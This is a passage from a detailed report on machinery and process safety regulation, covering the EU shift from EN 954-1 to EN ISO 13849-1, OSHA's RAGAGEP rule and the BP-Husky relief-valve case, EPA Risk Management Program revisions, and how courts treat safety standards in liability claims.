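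They are right about standards, since a presumption of conformity can only help a builder show compliance with a requirement already in the law. But "limbo" is partly unfair. The same amending law postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products to August 2028, so leaving machinery under that Act would not have protected the forklift driver any sooner. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require machines with self-evolving behaviour to record safety decisions. However, a forklift with frozen software may fall outside that rule. Where the record does exist, it may be used only to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks, and the driver and the safety representative have no right to see it.

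## The withdrawal of EN 954-1 and the move to performance levels

When a new standard replaces a listed one, the Commission sets a date on which the old one stops giving a presumption of conformity. For EN 954-1, long the main European standard for machine controls, that date was 28 December 2009. An extension appeared in September but did not last, and machine builders spent the autumn unsure which standard would give them a presumption of conformity in the new year. The Commission then postponed the date by two years, but did not publish the postponement until 29 December.

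### The five categories of EN 954-1

EN 954-1 graded a safety control by what its circuit did when a part failed. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, describes five categories. Their definitions have changed little since the standard appeared in 1996.

| Category | What the control must have | What a fault can do |
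|---|---|---|
| B | Parts that withstand the expected conditions of use | Disable the safety function |
| 1 | Well-tried parts and design principles | Disable it, but less often |
| 2 | Automatic tests at suitable intervals | Disable it until the next test |
| 3 | A design in which no single fault disables the function | Disable it only if undetected faults build up |
| 4 | As Category 3, with faults detected in time or a design that tolerates several | Not disable it |

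On the machine with the spinning blade, a Category 1 control could use one sturdy switch under the cover. A Category 3 control would usually have two switches, each wired to its own contactor (a heavy-duty relay that cuts the motor's power), so the blade would still stop if one contactor welded shut. A builder could check most of this from the circuit diagram by asking what would happen if each part failed. In an article giving ten reasons not to use EN 954-1, Severn, editor of the trade website MachineBuilding.net, accepted that it was simpler and cheaper to use than its successors.

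A circuit diagram doesn't show how long the switches will last, how many faults the tests will catch, or whether one power surge could destroy both channels. DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, says the need to assess all three was clear by 2000.

Another gap in EN 954-1 was programmable electronics. A programmable controller can fail in many more ways than a relay, which has only a few predictable failure modes. Apfeld, Bömer and colleagues (2009) point out in *Praktische Erfahrungen mit der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* that builders could assess programmable controls only with the help of IEC 61508.

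### How EN ISO 13849-1 arrives at a performance level

The successor, EN ISO 13849-1, keeps the categories and adds three measures.

- **Mean time to dangerous failure** describes how long one channel runs, on average, before it fails in a way that would stop it from doing its safety job. The standard calls 3 to 10 years low, 10 to 30 medium and 30 to 100 high. It is a statistical average, so a value of 50 years means that about one channel in 50 fails each year, and no particular channel has to last that long.
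- **Diagnostic coverage** is the share of dangerous failures that the control's own tests detect. Coverage of 60% to 90% is low, 90% to 99% is medium, and anything higher is high.
- **Common-cause measures** protect against one event disabling both channels. A checklist awards up to 100 points, for example 15 for separating the channels' wiring and 20 for using different technologies. Controls in Categories 2, 3 and 4 need at least 65.

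The checklist matters because a second channel is useful only if it survives whatever disabled the first. Hauke and colleagues explain that a second channel adds almost no benefit if 10% of dangerous failures share a cause. The standard's simplified method treats a checklist score of 65 points as equivalent to 2% of dangerous failures sharing a cause.

Together with the category, these measures determine a performance level, which corresponds to a range of hourly failure probabilities. The ranges below come from *Approaching standard EN ISO 13849-1 by designing a basic safety function* (Baudoin and Bello, 2014), a guide from the French institute for occupational safety, and the matching SILs come from Hauke and colleagues.

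| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Failures per million hours | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 100 | None |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 3 to 10 | SIL 1 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 3 | SIL 1 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 to 1 | SIL 2 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 to 0.1 | SIL 3 |

The performance level a safety function needs depends on whether the injury would be permanent, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it.

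EN ISO 13849-1 takes its use of failure probabilities from IEC 61508. Because IEC 61508 is not on the EU list, EN ISO 13849-1 gave this part of the method a legal status in machinery that it could not have had from IEC 61508 alone.

People disagreed about how big the change was. According to *Long live EN 954-1?* (Laidler, 2010), the Commission's machinery working group called it "a drastic evolution in the safety philosophy". Baudoin and Bello thought the new standard kept most of the old design principles and mainly added numbers. Both descriptions seem fair, since a builder might keep nearly the same circuit but would need a new kind of evidence for it.

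Britain voted against the new standard for a different reason. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2007), the British edition of the standard, the national committee feared that designers of complex programmable systems could follow it and still end up with inadequate safety. BSI recommended EN 62061 for those systems, at least until further guidance appeared.

### Two guard interlocks with the same circuit

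Suppose two builders each fit a Category 3 interlock to a machine guard. Both interlocks have two identical channels and low diagnostic coverage, and both score enough points for their measures against common-cause failure. The only difference is how long the parts last. The figures are invented.

| Part of each channel | Interlock A, mean years to dangerous failure | Interlock B, mean years to dangerous failure |
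|---|---|---|
| Guard switch | 150 | 15 |
| Logic relay | 300 | 30 |
| Contactor | 100 | 10 |

A channel fails if any of its parts fails, so the builder adds up the yearly failure rates, each of which is one divided by the mean time:

Interlock A: 1/150 + 1/300 + 1/100 = 0.02 a year, or a mean time of 50 years

Interlock B: 1/15 + 1/30 + 1/10 = 0.2 a year, or a mean time of 5 years

The standard's simplified table then gives the performance level. For Category 3 it reads as follows.

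| Mean time to dangerous failure of each channel | Low diagnostic coverage | Medium diagnostic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Low (3 to 10 years) | PL b | PL c |
| Medium (10 to 30 years) | PL c | PL d |
| High (30 to 100 years) | PL d | PL d |

Interlocks A and B were both Category 3 under EN 954-1, but A reaches PL d and B only PL b. Across the thousand machines in the earlier example, PL d means at most four dangerous failures a year, while PL b means between 12 and 40.

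The blade cover described earlier needs SIL 2, which corresponds to PL d, so interlock B would not be good enough. Better tests alone would raise interlock B only to PL c, so to reach PL d its builder would also have to use parts that last at least twice as long.

The two interlocks could even contain the same parts. Switches and contactors wear out with use, so if one machine's guard opens ten times as often, its switch and contactor last a tenth as long.

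Hauke and colleagues warn that the simplified method's broad classes can produce paradoxes. For example, replacing an unreliable but well-tested part with a more reliable one can move the control into a lower class. This happens because average diagnostic coverage gives more weight to parts that fail often, so the more reliable part can lower the average. The 2023 edition keeps the method, and ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a separate document of formulas, offers an alternative.

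### The autumn of 2009

CEN approved the new standard in October 2006. Builders then had three years, the longest transition possible according to Laidler, in which either standard gave a presumption of conformity. BSI planned to withdraw the British edition of EN 954-1 by November 2009, and the presumption from EN 954-1 was due to end a month later, just before the new Machinery Directive took effect.

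In mid-September 2009, *EN 954-1, official confirmation of extended transition period* (2009), a report on MachineBuilding.net, quoted a CEN official as saying that the Commission had extended the presumption to the end of 2012. The extension lasted less than two weeks, and on 23 September Rockwell Automation's *European Machinery Directive Standard may be back* (2009) told customers that the original deadline stood and that a final decision would follow a meeting on 7 and 8 December.

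Process Engineering's *EC reverses decision on machinery standard extension* (2009) described this as a change of mind after experts had objected. According to Apfeld and colleagues, however, CEN's letter cited a Commission decision that the Commission then said it had never taken. Even at the time, it may have been impossible to establish what had happened. Severn (2009), in *EN 954-1 and the role of standards makers and legislators*, says a standards committee member tried to find out what had gone wrong and discovered there was no paper trail.

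The working group agreed to an extension in December because most member states wanted one, according to *EN 954-1 gets a two-year extension … but confusion continues*. But EN 954-1 was not on the long list of standards for the new Directive that the Commission published on 18 December.

The Commission corrected this on 29 December, the day the new Directive took effect, with notice 2009/C 321/09 in the Official Journal. The Hungarian text of the notice, the European Commission's *A Bizottság közleménye az Európai Parlament és a Tanács 2006/42/EK irányelve végrehajtása* (2009), gives 31 December 2011 as the end of the presumption of conformity for EN 954-1. According to a footnote, the original date of 28 December 2009 had been postponed by two years.

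### Who wanted more time

Machine builders and control system builders asked for the delay. According to Drives & Controls' *EC delays Machinery Directive changes by at least three years*, their main complaint was that they often could not get the failure data the new calculations needed. Laidler, whose firm advises builders on compliance, thought it was "virtually impossible" to determine a performance level without this data.

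Apfeld and colleagues disagreed, saying that component makers already supplied much of the data and that the standard itself listed typical values for many parts, such as 150 years for a hydraulic valve made according to established safety principles. A builder without a maker's figure could still do the calculation. But Hauke and colleagues call the standard's values very conservative, so relying on them could force a builder to buy better parts or add tests that the machine did not need. Missing data probably raised the cost of following the new standard more often than it made compliance impossible.

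The other argument for delay concerned machine-specific standards, many of which still referred to EN 954-1. Laidler reports that by July 2009 standards bodies had published updates to only 53% of the 584 standards that needed them, which left about 270 unfinished. That figure may overstate the problem, because many standards probably needed only a new reference to the Directive. Still, a builder could have ended up following a current machine-specific standard that relied on an obsolete one for the machine's controls.

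Opponents of the delay included the German insurers' institute and several makers of safety components. Apfeld and colleagues argued that an extension would slow innovation and take away the advantage of companies that had already switched. Rockwell Automation also pointed to the time and money that many builders had spent preparing. This complaint seems fair, since companies that ignored the deadline would benefit most from a last-minute extension.

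Both groups of opponents had an interest in the outcome. The institute's experts had helped to write the new standard, and critics suspected that component makers wanted to sell new products. Peter Still of Schneider Electric, quoted by Process Engineering, denied this and said builders could often keep the same equipment, because the main differences were in the data supplied and how the parts fitted together.

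Neither side seems to have surveyed how many builders were ready. In 2011, the last year of the extension, Rockwell Automation reported that many companies supplying the European market were still working to EN 954-1, so at least some had not used the extra time to switch. In 2012 and 2013, ISO and the IEC asked 715 people at companies that build or use machines which standards their companies used, and Hauke and colleagues report that 90% used EN ISO 13849-1. The survey was about merging that standard with IEC 62061, so it may have attracted people who followed standards closely. The ISO committee stopped work on the merger in October 2015.

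### What builders lost at the end of 2011

Builders could still legally use EN 954-1 after 31 December 2011, because harmonised standards are voluntary. But a builder who sold the same machine on 30 December 2011 and again on 2 January 2012 had the presumption of conformity only for the first sale. For the second, the builder had to show that the controls met the Directive's requirements, and a file prepared for EN 954-1 would probably contain no failure probabilities to support that. For a hand-fed saw or a metal press, losing the presumption could also mean paying a notified body.

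The presumption depends on the official list, even when the list makes little engineering sense. On the day the notice appeared, Garside (2009) pointed out in a message to other product safety engineers that EN 62061 was still missing from the list for the new Directive. Builders who followed that newer standard apparently had no presumption for the time being, while those who followed EN 954-1 had one for two more years.

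The extension helped some builders less than others. Machine-specific standards take precedence, and those for industrial robots and some woodworking machines already referred to the newer standards, according to Process Engineering's *'Safety first' call after EU Machinery Directive extension* (2009). A robot builder who wanted the presumption of conformity from the robot standard therefore could not use EN 954-1 for the controls. EN 954-1 also did not deal properly with programmable controls, and Laidler warned that builders using them would have to assess them separately, for example with EN 62061.

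The next replacement was much easier. The 2008 edition of EN ISO 13849-1 lost its presumption of conformity on 30 June 2016, after a third edition had appeared. Hauke and colleagues did not expect the change to be difficult for most builders, because the new edition mainly clarified and updated the old one. Builders who had failure data and calculations on file could keep using most of them.

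## The United States: recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices

The American rule for chemical plants and refineries requires equipment to comply with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP) and lets each employer choose the practices. It has no equivalent of the European list that shows machine builders which edition of a standard gives a presumption of conformity, and when that presumption ends. For safety trips, an employer can choose ISA 84, the American counterpart of IEC 61511. If the employer departs from it, the government has to prove that the departure broke the rule. In the leading case on the meaning of RAGAGEP, which concerned relief valves, the government lost on nearly every count.

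### What the rule requires

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, issued the rule in 1992. Its number is 29 CFR 1910.119, but most people call it the PSM standard, for process safety management. Despite that name it is a binding regulation. It covers processes that involve highly hazardous chemicals, and four of its provisions matter most for a safety trip:

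- Under (d)(3)(ii), the employer must document that equipment complies with RAGAGEP.
- Under (d)(3)(iii), if existing equipment follows codes, standards or practices that are no longer in general use, the employer must determine and document that it is designed, maintained, inspected, tested and operating safely.
- Under (j)(4), the employer must inspect and test equipment in line with RAGAGEP. The frequency must match the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice, or be higher if operating experience shows the need.
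- Under (j)(5), the employer must correct equipment that is outside acceptable limits before using it again, or "in a safe and timely manner" if it takes steps to keep the operation safe in the meantime.

The owner of the pressure vessel from earlier therefore needs a file showing that the trip's sensor, logic and valve follow some accepted practice. If a test finds the valve stuck, the owner may keep running the vessel until a replacement arrives, but only if something else is in place to prevent a burst.

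Neither the rule nor OSHA's explanation of it defines RAGAGEP. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body that decides disputes between OSHA and employers, pointed this out in 2018. A non-mandatory appendix to the rule lists some sources of good practice, including published codes, consensus standards and technical reports from engineering societies.

### Why OSHA named no standards in 1992

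OSHA first planned to refer to codes and standards, but commenters warned that some of them "may be outdated" and no longer reflected a consensus on good engineering. OSHA instead adopted a phrase from participants in the rulemaking, "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2016), a memorandum to OSHA's regional offices, quotes the agency's view at the time of the rulemaking that the phrase would also include a facility's own internal standards, where appropriate.

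The history of ISA 84 supports that choice. Its first edition, S84.01, appeared in 1996, so a list drawn up in 1992 could not have included it, and OSHA would have needed a new rulemaking to add it. The general phrase covered S84.01 once engineers accepted it as good practice. The disadvantage is that neither employers nor inspectors can tell from the rule whether an employer's own method is good enough.

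### The letters on ISA 84 and the Formosa citation

In November 1999 ISA, which publishes S84.01, asked OSHA whether a company that followed S84.01 would comply with the related parts of the PSM standard, and whether OSHA would use S84.01 as its benchmark. OSHA (2000) answered the first question in a letter signed by Richard Fairfax, its head of enforcement. It would consider an employer compliant if the employer documented that it would follow S84.01, and met all of it along with the PSM standard's other requirements for safety instrumented systems. OSHA considered S84.01 RAGAGEP for these systems because it was a national consensus standard.

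OSHA replied to the second question that S84.01 was not the only acceptable practice and that conformity with it would be one factor among others. An employer could therefore count on OSHA's approval by choosing S84.01, but did not break any rule by choosing another practice. IEC 61511 has a similar position in Britain, except that OSHA did not call S84.01 a minimum.

In the letter, OSHA also noted that S84.01 did not define when a plant needs a safety instrumented system, so the employer had to decide. A company therefore could not breach S84.01 by leaving out a trip, although it might breach the PSM standard's separate duty to analyse hazards. Many processes that have safety instrumented systems fall outside the PSM standard. For those, OSHA warned that a system that did not conform with S84.01 might violate the General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act if related hazards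 could seriously harm employees. Oddly, that warning is blunter than OSHA's position on plants the PSM standard does cover. But the clause does not mention S84.01, and OSHA would still have to prove a serious hazard.

In April 2004 an explosion at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers. An operator had apparently bypassed the interlock on the bottom valve of a running reactor, which released vinyl chloride. Engineers often mention OSHA's citation of the company that year as an example of the agency using ISA 84 in enforcement. But a citation is only an accusation, and many end in settlement, so this one is weak evidence of what the PSM standard requires. In 2005 Fairfax wrote to ISA again and treated the 2004 edition of ISA 84, which was IEC 61511 with small changes, as RAGAGEP too.

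### The 2016 memorandum: the employer chooses

Galassi's memorandum is OSHA's fullest guidance on the phrase. It replaced a June 2015 version and describes how inspectors should handle four sources of good practice: codes that states and cities have widely adopted, consensus standards such as those of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), industry documents written through less formal procedures, and a company's internal standards. None ranks above the others, and the employer chooses among them. OSHA accepts a widely used published document wherever it is applicable and appropriate. If an employer has written its own standard, the inspector should assess whether it represents accepted good practice.

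If the employer departs from a "shall" or "must" provision in the document it has chosen, OSHA presumes a violation, though the employer may explain why its approach is still good practice. OSHA doesn't presume a violation when the employer departs from a "should" provision, so the inspector has to evaluate what the employer did instead.

This gives the word "shall" in ISA 84 legal force it does not have on its own. A company that adopts the standard may face a presumption against it for each requirement that applies to its equipment and tests. Choosing a vaguer document exposes it to fewer presumptions, so the rule could reward a company for choosing the less demanding text. Galassi limits this in several ways. An employer can't use a standard outside its intended field, such as ammonia refrigeration inspection practices in a refinery. If the chosen document leaves some hazards uncontrolled,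 the employer must add other practices. Selecting single provisions from several standards may also be inappropriate, because committees write each standard as a package.

An employer's internal standard can also be stricter than any published one. An employer that meets the published practice but breaks its own stricter rule may still be cited under another part of the PSM standard, such as the duty to follow its written test procedures. This could make companies cautious about writing ambitious internal rules. It also means that a strict manual doesn't help a company at inspection if its staff don't follow it.

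It is less clear how much of ISA 84 an inspector can enforce this way. According to Galassi, RAGAGEP applies to equipment design and maintenance, inspection and test practices, and test frequency. ISA 84 also requires competent staff and independent assessment. If a company adopts ISA 84 and tests its trips correctly but never appoints an independent assessor, OSHA might have to rely on another part of the PSM standard, or argue that a company cannot document that its equipment complies without the assessment.

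### Trips built to an older edition

Under Galassi's memorandum, an updated requirement applies to existing equipment only if the document explicitly makes it retroactive. Otherwise the PSM standard does not require the employer to upgrade, even when the new edition is more protective. Under (d)(3)(iii), however, the employer must still determine and document that the equipment is safe. The 2004 edition of ISA 84 stated this duty in nearly the same words in its clause on existing systems.

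Suppose a plant installed the vessel's trip in 1988, using relays and the company's own design rules. The owner does not have to rebuild it to ISA 84, but needs a written assessment of whether it is safe as designed, tested and operated. A British owner would also have to make any reasonably practicable improvements. The American owner may compare the trip with ISA 84, since that is the obvious way to show it is safe, but the rule doesn't require the owner to close every gap it could affordably close.

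### BP-Husky: the citation and the 3% limit

Between September and December 2009, OSHA inspected a refinery in Oregon, Ohio, that BP Products North America operated and BP-Husky Refining owned. OSHA issued three citations in March 2010, and the companies settled two of them. The third, which alleged wilful violations of the PSM standard, went to a 19-day hearing on 65 items, for which OSHA had proposed $2.87 million in penalties. The judge upheld five items and reduced the total to $35,000. OSHRC then reviewed 56 items. On 27 September 2018, eight and a half years after the citations, it upheld two of them and set a single penalty of $7,000.

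| Items | Subject | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Pressure loss in the inlet pipes of relief valves | Vacated | OSHA did not prove that its 3% limit was the only good practice |
| 5 | Relief valves that were too small or had too much back pressure | Vacated | BP had taken interim measures until it could replace them |
| 2 | Relief valve on a butane drum | Vacated | OSHA did not prove that the drum was in service |
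| 18 | Pressure relief on nine heat exchangers | Vacated | OSHA did not prove missing documents or a breach of the ASME code |
| 2 | Firefighting water pipes connected to other water systems | Upheld, $7,000 | Outdated design with no documented safety assessment |
| 9 | Buildings that an explosion could damage | Vacated | BP had acted on the recommendations in its own studies |

The first group matters most for the meaning of RAGAGEP. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high and closes once the pressure at the valve has fallen to a lower level. While the valve is open, friction in the pipe between them makes the pressure at the valve lower than the pressure in the vessel. Suppose a valve opens at 100 psi and closes at 93. If friction lowers the pressure by 3 psi, the valve stays open at 97, but if friction lowers it by 8 psi, the pressure at the valve drops to 92 and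 the valve closes. The flow then stops, which ends the friction, so the pressure at the valve returns to 100 psi and the valve reopens. This rapid opening and closing, which engineers call "chatter", can break the installation and release the contents.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) has a recommended practice for such valves, API 520. Its Part II recommended that the inlet loss should not exceed 3% of the pressure at which the valve opens, but added that "an engineering analysis of the valve performance" might permit more. BP's policy used that option to allow existing valves a loss of up to 7%, or up to the gap between opening and closing pressure if that was smaller, and described this reasoning as the engineering analysis. In the example, a 7% loss would leave the valve sensing 93 psi, the pressure at which it closes. BP was already revising the policy, and lowered the limit to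 5% six weeks after the inspection began.

OSHA argued that a 3% limit was the only good practice for any American oil refinery. API 520 let refineries exceed 3% on the basis of an engineering analysis, but API had never explained how to do one, so OSHA thought no refinery could use the option. OSHRC disagreed because API 520 did not require any particular method, and API would have had no reason to introduce the option in 1994 and reaffirm it in 2003 and 2011 if no refinery could use it. OSHRC accepted that a 3% limit was good practice, but not that it was necessarily the outer limit for existing valves.

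OSHRC also decided that the most relevant source of good engineering practice was the one the employer had relied on, because the PSM standard leaves the method to the employer. OSHA had also pointed to valve makers' manuals, the ASME code and Ohio law, but BP had relied on API 520, so the case depended on what API 520 allowed.

### What OSHRC left open

The OSHRC majority declined to consider any limit other than 3%, because OSHA had alleged only a breach of that limit and had never amended its citation. The majority therefore did not hold that BP's 7% limit was good practice, and it accepted that the record suggested a loss above 5% would leave too small a safety margin.

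Commissioner Attwood dissented on this point. She agreed that 3% was not the only acceptable practice, but thought both sides had also argued over whether BP's own limits were good enough. She would have upheld the ten items, out of 20, for valves with losses above 5%. For its analysis, BP had only calculated the loss at each valve and compared it with the company limit. OSHA argued in the alternative that an analysis of a valve's performance should at least include checking the installation itself for signs of chatter. From an engineering standpoint, that argument seems stronger than the one OSHA lost on, because a company can set a higher limit without analysing any particular valve.

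The decision is therefore a narrower defeat for OSHA than the penalty suggests, and a better-drafted citation might have won on half of the valves. Such a case is still expensive to prove. All the measurements came from a $6 million study of the refinery's 1,800 relief valves, which BP had commissioned. BP objected that OSHA should not use a company's voluntary audit against it, but OSHRC allowed the evidence because the study updated information that the PSM standard required. At a plant that had measured nothing, OSHA would have had to do the calculations itself or bring a simpler case about missing records.

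OSHRC's rulings on the other items set further limits. The rule requires an employer to "document" compliance. The heat exchanger items failed because OSHA tried to show that the equipment did not comply with the ASME code but offered no evidence about BP's documents. For the undersized valves, OSHRC held that the duty to document compliance is not continuous. An employer can wait to document compliance until a known fault is corrected, if it takes adequate interim measures and makes the repair in good time. OSHA's original proposal had required correction before further use, but OSHA added the interim option after commenters pointed out that shutting a process down is also dangerous.

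The two items OSHA won were about old equipment. The refinery dated from 1919, when one water system commonly served every purpose, and some pipes still connected the firefighting water to other systems. BP's expert testified that nobody would design the water system that way now. OSHRC held that (d)(3)(iii) presumes a hazard when equipment follows an outdated practice, so OSHA did not have to prove one. BP had no document showing that the connections were safe, even though a few months before the inspection its own audit had called for a hazard analysis.

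### What this means for a plant that departs from ISA 84

The reasoning in BP-Husky also applies to safety instrumented systems, although the decision did not involve them. If OSHA cited an employer over such a system, the strength of its case would depend mainly on what the employer had written down.

A company that has adopted ISA 84 and breaks one of its firm requirements is in a weak position. ISA 84 is then both the most relevant source and the one OSHA wants to enforce, and under the 2016 memorandum OSHA presumes a violation. If the company skips the proof tests that it specified for the vessel's trip, BP-Husky will do little to help it, because the API 520 provision in that case was a "should" with an express alternative, and many provisions of ISA 84 are not worded as "should" and offer no alternative.

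The decision protects a company much better where ISA 84 leaves a choice. One example is the tolerable frequency of an accident. The vessel's trip needed SIL 2 for a limit of 0.0005 bursts a year. With a limit of 0.005 and the same demand rate, the answer changes:

0.005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.05

That is SIL 1. OSHA could not prove a breach of ISA 84 merely by showing that most companies would have chosen the stricter target, just as it could not make API's 3% the only permitted figure. It would have to prove that the lax target was outside accepted practice. In Britain, HSE can use its published limits on tolerable risk, and the operator bears the burden of proof.

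If a company relies on an internal standard instead of ISA 84, OSHA has to show that the internal standard is not good practice. If OSHA only listed the differences from ISA 84, it would repeat its mistake in BP-Husky, and it had already conceded in its 2000 letter that ISA 84 was not the only acceptable standard. But an internal standard is not automatically acceptable. If it omitted regular proof tests, for example, OSHA could use ISA 84, manufacturers' manuals and expert witnesses to show that the industry generally considers such tests necessary.

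An employer that has chosen no source of good practice is in the worst position, because it has none of its own to defend. Under the memorandum, inspectors are to cite it for failing to document compliance with good practice, "such as" a standard that applies to the equipment. Employers can also be cited for old trips, since OSHA has to prove only that the design practice is no longer in general use and the assessment is missing, along with the usual elements of employee exposure and employer knowledge.

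So OSHA can penalize a refinery more easily for a missing file than for poor engineering judgement. The fines alone gave a refinery little reason to change its engineering, because the maximum for a serious violation was $7,000 at the time. The same file may matter much more in a civil suit after an accident, where far more money is at stake.

### The EPA's parallel rule

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates many of the same plants to protect people and the environment outside them. The Program 3 tier of its Risk Management Program has provisions on good engineering practice modelled on the PSM standard, and the Program 2 tier has simpler ones. The EPA tightened both sets of provisions in March 2024. Section IV.K of EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on 24 February, would undo some of these changes and keep others.

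| Change made in 2024 | Proposal of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Program 3 plants must keep their safety information "up to date" | Keep |
| Plants in both programs must "ensure and document" compliance with RAGAGEP | Return to "ensure" for Program 2 and "document" for Program 3 |
| Program 2 plants can no longer point to federal or state rules, or industry design codes, as automatic evidence of compliance | Keep |
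| Program 3 hazard analyses must identify safety gaps between the standards used for the design and the current versions | Remove |
| Program 3 plants must report the recommendations from that comparison that they declined | Remove |

After BP-Husky, the second change may be more than a drafting detail. OSHA lost some of the heat exchanger items in that case because it tried to prove bad equipment under a rule about documents. Under the EPA's 2024 wording, an owner who fails to ensure that the equipment complies breaks the rule regardless of what its documents contain. The proposal would bring back the narrower duty for Program 3, which the EPA presents as a way to avoid confusion with OSHA's text. OSHRC's decisions do not bind the EPA, but an owner facing an EPA penalty could then make the same argument about the word "document".

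The gap analysis would push old plants towards the current ISA 84 more directly than any other requirement. The owner of a trip designed to S84.01 in 1998 would have to compare it with the current edition during the hazard analysis every five years. The owner could decline to upgrade but would have to report that decision to the EPA.

In 2024 the EPA defended this as a clarification of an existing duty. Companies objected that it burdened hazard analysis teams with work they might be poorly suited to do, and that the EPA had not counted the cost. The EPA now largely accepts the first objection. It also worries that teams might avoid recording an idea as a "recommendation" if they would have to explain publicly why they declined it. A long list of declined recommendations, it adds, could alarm neighbours without helping them.

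The EPA still expects owners to review new standards regularly. Where a new edition is more protective but not retroactive, it expects them to evaluate thoroughly how the older process can still be safe, and it does not accept the lack of an accident so far as sufficient. If that duty already exists, removing the clause should save careful companies little work. Most of the proposal's estimated savings, about $235 million to $242 million a year, relate to a different subject, the adoption of safer technologies. Removing the clause would eliminate the explicit comparison, which an inspector can check, and the report on what the owner declined. The concern about what teams write down is a reasonable argument against the report but hardly one against the comparison.

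Opponents of the proposal point to the record of accidents. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths at plants under the program since 2004. The EPA attributes 52% of reportable accidents between 2004 and 2023 to equipment failure. Neither figure shows how many accidents a comparison with newer standards would have prevented. The EPA cannot easily find out, because it does not collect the names of the standards that Program 3 plants use. In the proposal, it asks whether it should start collecting them.

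### Unfinished rules at both agencies

The EPA's proposal was still not final at the beginning of December 2026. OMB, the White House budget office that reviews major regulations, lists it at the proposed rule stage in its regulatory agenda. The public comment period had closed by August, and the law firm Spencer Fane predicted in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that the rule would be final before the end of the year. The timing matters to plant owners because several obligations in the 2024 rule begin in May 2027 (Duvall, Lanham and colleagues, *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again*, 2026). Court challenges to the 2024 rule have been on hold since March 2025.

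Owners have reason to wait before spending money, because the EPA has repeatedly changed the rule. It added the words "up to date" for Program 3 in 2017, removed them in 2019, restored them in 2024 and now proposes to keep them. Most of the 2017 rule never took effect, according to the EPA's web page *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). None of these changes removed the basic duty to follow RAGAGEP.

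OSHA has moved more slowly. *OSHA PSM Rule Revisions Revived*, an undated note from the law firm Reed Smith, says that changes to the PSM standard had been expected for almost a decade, and that work on them stalled when President Trump took office and later resumed. In its September 2025 regulatory agenda, OSHA listed the revision among its long-term actions. J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reports that OSHA had moved the revision to that list from a more active stage. The next agenda, published in July 2026, contained 30 OSHA proposals. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* (2026) describes it as strongly deregulatory, in line with an order to eliminate ten regulations for each new one. A stricter PSM standard therefore seems unlikely soon, and employers still work under the four provisions that OSHA wrote in 1992.

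## Courts: functional safety standards as evidence in negligence and product liability

OSHA's eight-year case over the BP-Husky refinery ended in a $7,000 penalty. Civil claims after an accident can be far larger. In *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors*, the High Court judgment on who was at fault for the Buncefield explosion, Steel (2009) reports that neighbours, local businesses and oil companies claimed more than £750 million. Those claims were more than a hundred times the criminal fines. Courts in Britain and the United States generally accept a voluntary safety standard as evidence in such cases, but rarely treat it as decisive.

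### Standard of care and product defect

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable firm would have in the same position, and that this caused the harm. The level of care the court expects is called the standard of care, which is not a written document despite its name.

Product liability concerns the state of the product more than the conduct of the firm. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) explains that American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, a warning defect if a better warning would have prevented the injury, and a design defect if its design is too dangerous. To judge a design, courts may ask whether it was as safe as a consumer would expect, whether its risks outweighed its usefulness, or whether a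 reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable however careful it was.

Suppose the machine with the spinning blade injures a worker because the interlock on its cover failed. EN ISO 13849-1 could come into the case in three ways:

- As evidence of what a reasonable firm does: an expert uses the standard to explain how careful builders deal with a failing switch, and the court weighs this with everything else.
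- As a defence: the builder shows that the interlock reached the required PL d, and argues that nobody could have expected more.
- As proof of breach: the worker shows that it reached only PL b, and argues that this settles the matter.

American courts accept the first use much more readily than the other two. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed 107 reported decisions that discuss industry standards and found that compliance was almost never conclusive and non-compliance was rarely enough by itself. They collected the cases by keyword search and drafted the survey with help from ChatGPT, so it is a better guide to which arguments recur than to how often each one succeeds.

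*Bhoodai v. Garant-Maschinenhandel GmbH* (Royal, 2022) resembles the blade machine case. It concerned a claim over poorly guarded rollers on a German bag-making machine. A federal judge in Georgia let the jury hear about ISO standards but would not instruct it that violating one was automatically a breach.

A claimant can also use a standard to show that a safer design was possible. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a federal appeals court let an expert rely on an American standard that came out after the machine was made, because the question was what engineers could have built. A claimant may even be able to use a standard that applies only abroad. An article in Machine Design, a trade magazine, gives the hypothetical example of a company that replaces an easily defeated guard switch with a better one, but only on machines that need a CE mark to be sold in Europe. According to the article, an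 injured American's lawyer will ask why Europeans got the safer machine, and the company will have no good answer.

### Does a voluntary standard set the standard of care?

An injured person's lawyer would like to argue that the firm departed from IEC 61508 and was therefore liable. The argument needs five premises:

1. A reasonable firm takes the precautions that its industry recognises as necessary.
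2. The standard records those precautions accurately.
3. The standard applied to this firm, this hazard and this date.
4. A firm that leaves out one of its precautions has taken too little care.
5. The harm would not have happened if the firm had followed the standard.

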